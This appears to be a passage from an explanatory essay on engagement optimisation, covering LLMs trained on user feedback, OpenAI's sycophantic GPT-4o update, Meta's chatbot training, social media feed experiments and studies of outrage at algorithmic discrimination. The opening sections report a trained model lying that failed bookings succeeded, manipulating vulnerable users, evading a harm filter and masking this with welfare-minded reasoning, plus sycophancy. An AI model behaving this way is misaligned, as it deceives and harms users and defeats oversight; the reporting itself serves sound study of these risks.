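The same loop can train a chatbot, with a reply in place of a video and a thumbs-up in place of watch time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

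They used four kinds of conversation:

- Users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and liked replies that encouraged them. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.
- Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time. It learned to leave out the drawbacks.
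- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. It learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Real people seeking help might well prefer honest advice, so in the conversations about temptation the researchers had only some users reward the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when just 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the researchers removed that description.

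Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful replies, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but the chatbot that had lied about bookings learned to talk users out of making them instead, which the filter was worse at spotting.

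When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Someone checking that reasoning for a plan to exploit people would usually have found expressions of concern for their welfare instead. The researchers caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its replies.

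The training covered only one or two replies at a time. Longer runs, of up to ten replies, were unstable and did not produce much more harm. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the harm came from the training signal, since a thumbs-up records how a person feels just after reading a reply.

The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the ratings were unrealistic, particularly those from users who tried something harmful and enjoyed it. They reply that, given the 2% result, training could produce manipulation even if only a few people would reward bad advice. This is a good argument that training could find such people, but it remains unclear how many there are and how much worse off they would be.

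### The GPT-4o update

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

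The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

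Before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the model on the strength of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Nobody planned the flattery, but people chose to launch the model despite a warning.

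OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people can look back and say that a conversation was bad for them. But in the worked example, hooking the user becomes worthwhile because the system looks further ahead. A long-term measure solves this only if the system can't raise it by changing what satisfies people.

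We can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the episode, because OpenAI changed several things at once. A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that human feedback favours agreement less than many people suppose. It examined three sets of human choices between chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a public website and 1.5 among annotators from five countries. Most often, the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was also for agreeing with true claims, which is the right thing to do.

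The average hides some large differences. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the website's visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training that is good at finding where agreement is rewarded could exploit such cases, much as Williams and colleagues' model found its 2%.

Training a chatbot to be empathetic and supportive can also make it agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one language model grade another's replies. They chose grading rules that were based on values such as empathy and supportiveness and seemed likely to favour flattery. Training on rules that stressed those values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on rules that played them down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question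 had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

### When engagement is the stated goal

OpenAI treated the flattery as a mistake, but some developers train language models for engagement on purpose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. On a simulated social network, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A relative increase that large can start from a low rate, and the audience was again simulated.

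Simulated audiences are becoming more like real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator trained on logs from a Chinese-language platform, covering 2.5 million users and 636 million responses. It predicts how a person would respond to a new item based on their history, and developers can use these predictions as a reward for training other models. Using real logs partly addresses the criticism that researchers invent their users' behaviour. But the logs record what people did, not whether they were glad of it, so a model trained this way can be rewarded for engagement that people regret.

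*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran the whole loop on real people to improve its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a model to predict the rankings. It trained other models on live traffic to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used these predictions to select examples and train the next version, then released it and collected new data. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how often people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

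The exception was version 12. On user traffic, its replies scored higher with the preference model than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but real users engaged with it about as often as before and 2.9% less deeply. Training had produced replies that raised predicted preference without appealing more to users. Every experiment with simulated users calls for similar caution, since some of what a model learns there may work only on the simulation. Meta responded by aiming for smaller gains in predicted preference with each version, and engagement began to rise again.

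Meta's training optimised one reply at a time, which should limit any incentive to change users gradually. But the company also compared versions over a week and looked for those that kept people engaged, which resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests. A version that made people more dependent on the chatbot within the week would have done well, whether or not anyone at Meta wanted that. Eight releases are too few for much selection of this kind, and Nie and colleagues don't report that it happened. They judged the chatbots on engagement, safety and how well they stayed in character. None of these measures would distinguish users who were glad of the extra conversation from those who regretted it.

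## What have real social media feeds done to their users?

Evidence from real feeds and their users bears on three different claims:

- Feeds amplify certain content. For example, they show people more angry posts than they would see without ranking.
- Feeds change people. Someone who uses one comes to hold different opinions or to dislike political opponents more.
- Feeds leave people worse off by their own lights, meaning by standards they accept themselves.

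The claims that a feed shows users angry posts, changes their opinions and harms them each need their own evidence, because users may not take the posts seriously, and those whose opinions change may be glad of it.

### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen users' bonds with friends and family and improve their well-being, and he expected users to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, reported that the change was also a response to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017, which made the company fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

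The company's new measure of success was "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends or strangers. Arguments produce a lot of comments, so they could score highly even though the scale didn't mention anger. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

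BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook's data scientists found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but used what worked.

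The change partly succeeded by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. In spring 2020, the company removed it for civic and health information. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company knew about the harm, though it still did not intend it.

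Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A vice president of engineering said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that a company team worked to limit the damage. An earlier report had covered a 2018 slide containing the claim that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". NDTV's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness* covers the company's response to the charge that executives had shelved that research.

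The spokesman was rejecting a much larger claim than the data scientists had made. They had said that the new ranking rewarded angry posts and that people who wrote posts for a living had noticed. The documents support this fairly well, because BuzzFeed, several political parties and Facebook's own staff all reported it, although BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had reason to complain. The documents are much weaker evidence that Facebook made its users angrier people.

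### Ten tweets from each feed

Outsiders can measure amplification by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this for 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. If someone follows a lot of angry people, both sets will contain angry tweets, so any difference between the sets comes from the ranking.

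Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference in ratings between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
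| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. A language model's ratings of the tweets' emotions and hostility showed much the same pattern. Readers felt slightly happier after the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back.

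The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers only one moment. It may also understate the effect of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. According to Milli and colleagues, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that ranking favoured emotional tweets.

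There is good evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified anger, but ranking may not have the same effect on every platform. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that chronological feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content than ranked ones.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

Academics ran that experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. It covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers moved some of them to chronological feeds from October to December. According to the abstract in IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these people spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But neither their political attitudes nor their polarisation detectably changed.

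Two related experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that neither changed attitudes. The result for reshares is striking because Facebook's data scientists had blamed reshares for much of the trouble. Solomon Messing reports in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, the opposite of what a "filter bubble" would do.

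These results count against the idea that people's opinions depend on the algorithm from week to week, but it may have changed people earlier in ways that turning it off doesn't undo. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested this. The researchers paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% of them already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could also study what happened when people turned the algorithm on.

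Among these 1,206 people, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current news to the right by 0.12 SD. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also became less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among the other 3,759 people, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

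Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists (27%, compared with 22% in the chronological feed) and far fewer by news organisations (11%, compared with 27%). People who turned it on began following more accounts run by conservative activists, and they continue to see posts from those accounts after going back to a chronological feed. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

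Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, acknowledges in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects on opinion are small by the usual conventions. She points out that seven weeks is short compared with the years people have spent on such feeds. The effects might grow over those years or level off once people have found the accounts they like.

It is also unclear whether anyone intended the conservative tilt. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as you would expect if the tilt were a by-product of ranking for engagement. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, and an experiment on users can't show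 what X's engineers intended.

### Moving the hostile posts

Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect how much people disliked the other party. But a chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways, and some of the differences may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of only one kind of post. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

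The study consisted of two experiments during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 people who used X through a web browser. After three days of normal use, a browser extension reordered some of their feeds for a week. One experiment, with 727 people, compared normal feeds with feeds in which hostile posts appeared much lower down, so that people saw 91% fewer of them. The other, with 529 people, compared normal feeds with feeds that contained 23% more hostile posts.

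Afterwards, participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Most participants had not noticed that the extension affected their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), also reports a shift of about two points, with no detectable difference between the parties.

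Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes two points sound like a lot, but the national change has been slow and lasting, whereas the researchers surveyed people right after a single week and did not test how long the warmth lasted. Anger and sadness rose or fell by about four or five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but a survey after the experiment showed no significant difference.

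The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but it doesn't measure how much X's ranking affects them. Hiding nine-tenths of these posts warmed people's feelings by only two points, so the extra ones that ranking adds to a chronological feed would probably have a smaller effect over the same week. This may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation. Ranking could still have a larger effect over several years.

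In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and they concluded that any loss to the platform would be small. I am less sure, because people liked 4.15% of posts when they saw fewer hostile ones and 4.96% when their feeds were unchanged. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, the share of posts liked fell by about a sixth, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

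In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. They summarize the result in their subtitle as "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". Of the 17,095 people who installed their browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, which makes it harder to say how the rest would have responded.

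### YouTube and its viewers' tastes

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers from moderate videos to extreme ones. To measure how much the recommendations contribute, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approximated this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

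The study used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top suggestion, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

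The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another test, a bot switched from far-right to moderate news, and within about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from its sidebar, though they stayed longer on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, but this goes a little beyond the evidence, because earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. Bots also have no tastes to change, so they can't show whether angry videos hook some viewers, as in the worked example of the far-sighted ranker. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube keeps offering people ever more extreme videos, at least since 2019, when the company changed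 its algorithm.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments in which a total of 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of the experiments, some people got balanced recommendations, while others got three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched for every one that disagreed. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, people watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and the results also provided little support for the theory that recommendations polarise users.

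Participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of vulnerable people. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, the average video became slightly more extreme as bots followed recommendations. In another, people who watched extremist channels tended to subscribe to them already, although they may have first found those channels through recommendations.

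There is modest evidence that feeds change people. Hostile posts make people a little colder toward the other party, at least for a while, and X's algorithm moved some people's opinions. None of the experiments supports the idea that feeds radicalise large numbers of people within weeks.

These experiments might also miss part of the effect, because they change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's alone. When a Polish party writes nastier posts because Facebook's ranking rewards them, people with chronological feeds see those posts too. Comparing them with people who have ranked feeds would then show no difference, even if both groups had become angrier.

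### Worse off by their own lights

A change in someone's opinions is not in itself a harm. Someone who turned on X's algorithm and became more conservative may think he now understands politics better. To show that a feed leaves people worse off by their own standards, researchers have to ask them what they want or how their lives are going.

Milli and colleagues found that participants liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own tests showed that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the ranked ones.

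Twitter's feed looks worse when compared with what people would choose on reflection. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter selected. But they were less hostile mainly because they left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. A feed that gives people what they say they want might therefore suit them better without doing much to reduce attacks on the other side.

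*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how 715 American X users ranked basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts on X. Scores ranged from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified scored −0.15, so it tended to promote posts expressing values that people cared less about. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat study found a slight match for Republicans.

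Replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, probably because people also reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A Democrat who keeps replying to strangers' posts about immigration to say they are wrong may therefore see more posts like those. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Some people also want to read views they reject, so showing them posts that don't fit their values is not always a disservice.

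There is even less evidence about how feeds affect users' well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on it. So of the three claims, the one that feeds leave people worse off by their own standards has the weakest support, at least for the average user.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation, a large effect, and does nothing to anyone else, the average falls by only 0.02 SD. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of how turning on the algorithm affected political attitudes had a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a change of 0.02 SD. If the student who watches angry videos until three in the morning is one of those 2%, his lost sleep and broken friendship with his sister would hardly affect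 the result. To find people like him, researchers would have to follow heavy users for months and measure things such as sleep, which none of these experiments did.

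## Are people less outraged when a machine does the harm?

Two companies reject nearly every woman who applies for an engineering job, one because a personnel specialist gives women low scores and the other because a computer program does. The harm to the women is the same, but someone who believes that a program has no aims of its own may find the second company less offensive. Psychologists have tested for this difference with invented stories about hiring, accidents and other events, changing only whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

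### Two kinds of mind

In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of characters such as a baby, a dog and a robot. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the psychologists called agency and experience. Agency includes planning, self-control and telling right from wrong, while experience includes feeling fear and pain. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) summarises the findings as showing that people see a lot of both in humans, but only moderate agency and very little experience in machines.

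Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for what observers believe about a mind, and those beliefs may be wrong. In this research, "agency" means a capacity that observers perceive, and it combines intentional agency with part of what makes someone a fair target of blame.

People who deal directly with machines also think them less capable of intentional action than humans and less responsible for outcomes. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) found this in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, which combined 146 studies comparing human partners with artificial ones, such as chatbots and robots, that performed equally well. They found no clear difference in trust.

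Kurt Gray and others went on to argue that people understand wrongdoing as one mind harming another. A man who kicks a dog fits this pattern, but a falling branch that hits the dog does not, because a branch has no mind. The theory, known as moral dyad theory, makes a prediction about machines:

1. The more clearly people see a mind that can plan harming a mind that can suffer, the more wrong they think the act is.
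2. A woman who unfairly loses a job suffers whether a person or a program rejected her.
3. People see less capacity to plan in the program.
4. So they will think the program's act is less wrong.

The theory also suggests that condemnation should rise if the machine seems more capable of planning, or if people learn that a person behind it is to blame. It doesn't predict that outrage will disappear, because people think machines have some agency.

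Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, argue that moral judgments depend on whether people think the wrongdoer can feel, as well as whether they think the victim can. In their view, people see something as a full moral agent only if it can understand what others feel, which requires feelings of its own. If so, people may judge a machine less harshly partly because they think it can't feel.

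### Hiring at AeonTech

Kurt Gray also worked on the best-known test of the prediction, a set of eight studies that Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of the studies, participants read about an invented technology company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women because they got low scores at the first screening. Some participants were told that a human specialist gave the scores, and others that a self-learning program called SigmaEvalu8 did. The story resembles the case of a real program, built by Amazon, that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

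The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100 in five of the studies.

| Study | What people rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the screener discriminated | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| 1 | Whether the screener was prejudiced | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 3 | Outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| 4 | Blame, punishment and anger for hiring few women | 54.4 | 59.7 |
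| 4 | Praise, reward and approval for hiring many women | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| 8 | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

Most participants agreed that the program had discriminated, and many were angry about it. On average, they even leaned slightly toward agreeing that the program was prejudiced. Few seem to have reasoned that a program can't discriminate because it is only a tool.

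They were still less outraged than people who read about a human screener. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit. In Study 2, with 770 people, the difference was 12 points, or 0.42 standard deviations (SD). The difference nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for how prejudiced people thought the screener was. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that seeing less prejudice made people less angry, since angry people may also be quicker to see prejudice.

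The difference in outrage was not significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to recruit several hundred more, and it became significant after they did. Five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination also found less outrage when a machine did the harm. The gap ranged from 0.80 SD in the smallest sample, of 122 people, to 0.26 SD in the largest, a roughly representative British sample of 1,503. These studies differed in other ways too, but the British figure is probably the better guide to how the public would react. In that sample, the gap was clear among men but only borderline among women.

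Study 3 measured outrage at the company before and after people learned of the discrimination. Before they learned of it, average outrage was 23.6 if the company screened applicants with an algorithm and 11.4 if it used a specialist. The news raised outrage less for the algorithm (41 points) than for the specialist (49 points), but the final levels did not differ significantly, so using an algorithm would not have helped the company avoid anger.

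Study 4 found that people also give companies less credit when an algorithm does something good. Bigman and colleagues explain this in the same way, since people who think a program has no motives won't think it has good ones.

### Programmers, tools and experts

Study 6 tested whether learning about an algorithm's programmers changes how outraged people are when it discriminates. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human who discriminated and 5.52 for an algorithm. When participants read that the algorithm came from a company that underpaid women and treated them badly, outrage rose to 5.83, about the same as for the human. When they read instead that the company was run by women and paid everyone equally, outrage fell to 4.96. The theory predicts this, but Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have been reacting to what they had learned about the company.

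Study 7 comes closest to testing whether calling an AI system a tool makes people less angry. All 737 participants read about the same biased algorithm. One description called it "a tool that computes information" and compared it to a supercomputer. The other said it developed tastes and opinions as a human does. The humanlike description led participants to attribute more prejudice to the algorithm (59.8, versus 46.4 for the tool), but outrage was almost identical (51.8 versus 52.1).

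Bigman and colleagues think two effects cancelled each other out. Seeing more prejudice made people angrier, while something else, perhaps a tendency to trust or forgive a humanlike algorithm, made them less angry. That could be right, but they had predicted a rise in outrage and proposed the second effect only after the rise did not appear. The study does not support the idea that people are calmer about a harm just because they think of the machine as a tool.

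Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the outrage deficit either. In Study 5, 155 Norwegian technology workers imagined that the discrimination had happened at their own company. They too were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and the gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. Among those who read about the algorithm, workers who claimed more knowledge were less outraged, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Despite the difference in outrage, the workers were about equally likely in both cases to want an apology, an internal audit and efforts to hire more women.

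Teaching people where algorithmic bias comes from may not help much either. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports a hiring experiment with 716 people, in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views. Information about injustice in past hiring made people from historically advantaged groups more critical of discriminatory algorithms but made those from disadvantaged groups more positive about them. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports another experiment, in which telling people about systemic injustice made no significant difference. People may see biased data as nobody's doing, with no motive behind it to condemn as there is with a sexist programmer.

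### Is the deficit a mistake?

In Study 8, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They rated the company as 17.5 points less liable when an algorithm had done the screening than when a person had. Differences in how much prejudice the men perceived accounted for about 13 of those points, and the rest could have been due to chance.

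However, participants were told that this kind of claim requires discriminatory intent. Those who thought the program had none, and who saw no sign of it elsewhere in the company, applied the rule correctly when they gave a low rating. The study shows that a company may find it easier to defend itself against such a claim if software did the discriminating, but not that people would excuse the company under a rule that didn't require intent.

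Bigman and colleagues do not claim that the outrage deficit is irrational. A specialist who rejects women out of contempt insults them as well as denying them a job, and he may treat other women badly in future. If outrage is a response to contempt, it makes sense to feel less of it toward a program, which may also be easier to correct. But outrage also pushes companies to change, and women rejected by a program need that change as much as women rejected by a person.

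### Evidence against a general deficit

In the largest single experiment on this question, people held public bodies no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands for the study, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Participants held a public body more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed outside.

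This is compatible with the outrage deficit, because people can be less angry about an act and still hold the organisation fully responsible for it. It also resembles the final result of Bigman and colleagues' Study 3. But it is harder to reconcile with Studies 4 and 8, in which people judged a company less harshly when it had used an algorithm. The results may differ because people expect more of public bodies than of companies. Dutch people also had a recent scandal in mind, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm.

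The result for in-house systems gives public bodies a reason to buy algorithms from outside suppliers. How people divide blame among an organisation, its supplier and the system is a separate question.

Another finding contradicts the premise that people see less prejudice in algorithms. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman was also the lead author of the outrage studies, so differences in researchers' methods or loyalties are unlikely to explain the conflict. Bigman and colleagues' theory implies that the outrage deficit should shrink or reverse if people come to see algorithms as sexist, perhaps after years of news about biased ones.

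*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) did not find the deficit. People blamed both humans and machines more for breaking a norm than for following it, and the difference was the same for both. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human moral standards when they see the machines as acting autonomously.

Most participants in these experiments were judging discrimination against someone else, but *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) studied members of the groups that algorithms disadvantage. In one experiment, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes in admitting new doctors to its buildings. When the system had worked against Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospitals if the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.24 out of 7, compared with 4.04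 otherwise).

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that such data makes an algorithm seem to sort people into social groups as a prejudiced human would. In another of their experiments, women read about a recruiting program that was biased either against women or in their favour. Those who read about the bias against women were more likely to think the program relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women give up easily. This supports the link between humanlike motives and condemnation. But neither experiment included a human who discriminated, so they can't show whether targets of discrimination are less outraged by an algorithm than by a person.

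### The driver and the falling tree

All these cases involve unfair treatment. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of stories in *How Humans Judge Machines* and found that people often judged machines more harshly than they judged humans. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about the actions of either humans or machines. In one story, a driver swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In another, the official in charge of a coastal town facing a tsunami can either save half the residents for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. The official tries to save everyone, but the rescue fails and many people die.

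People judged the machine more harshly than the human in both stories, but they judged the human more harshly in stories about biased hiring, promotion and university admissions, as Bigman and colleagues' participants did. They also gave humans more credit for correcting a bias. They generally reacted less strongly when workers lost their jobs to technology than when they lost them to outsourcing or younger employees.

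To explain the pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues used people's ratings of how harmful each act was (H), how intentional it was (I) and how wrong it was (W). All three ran from 0 to 1. For wrongness, 0 meant "extremely right", 0.5 was neutral and 1 meant "extremely wrong". Leaving out a constant and random variation, their basic formulas were:

machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

humans: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

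The last term makes harm count for more when an act seems intentional. The middle term is negative because people think better of a harmless or helpful act if someone meant to do it.

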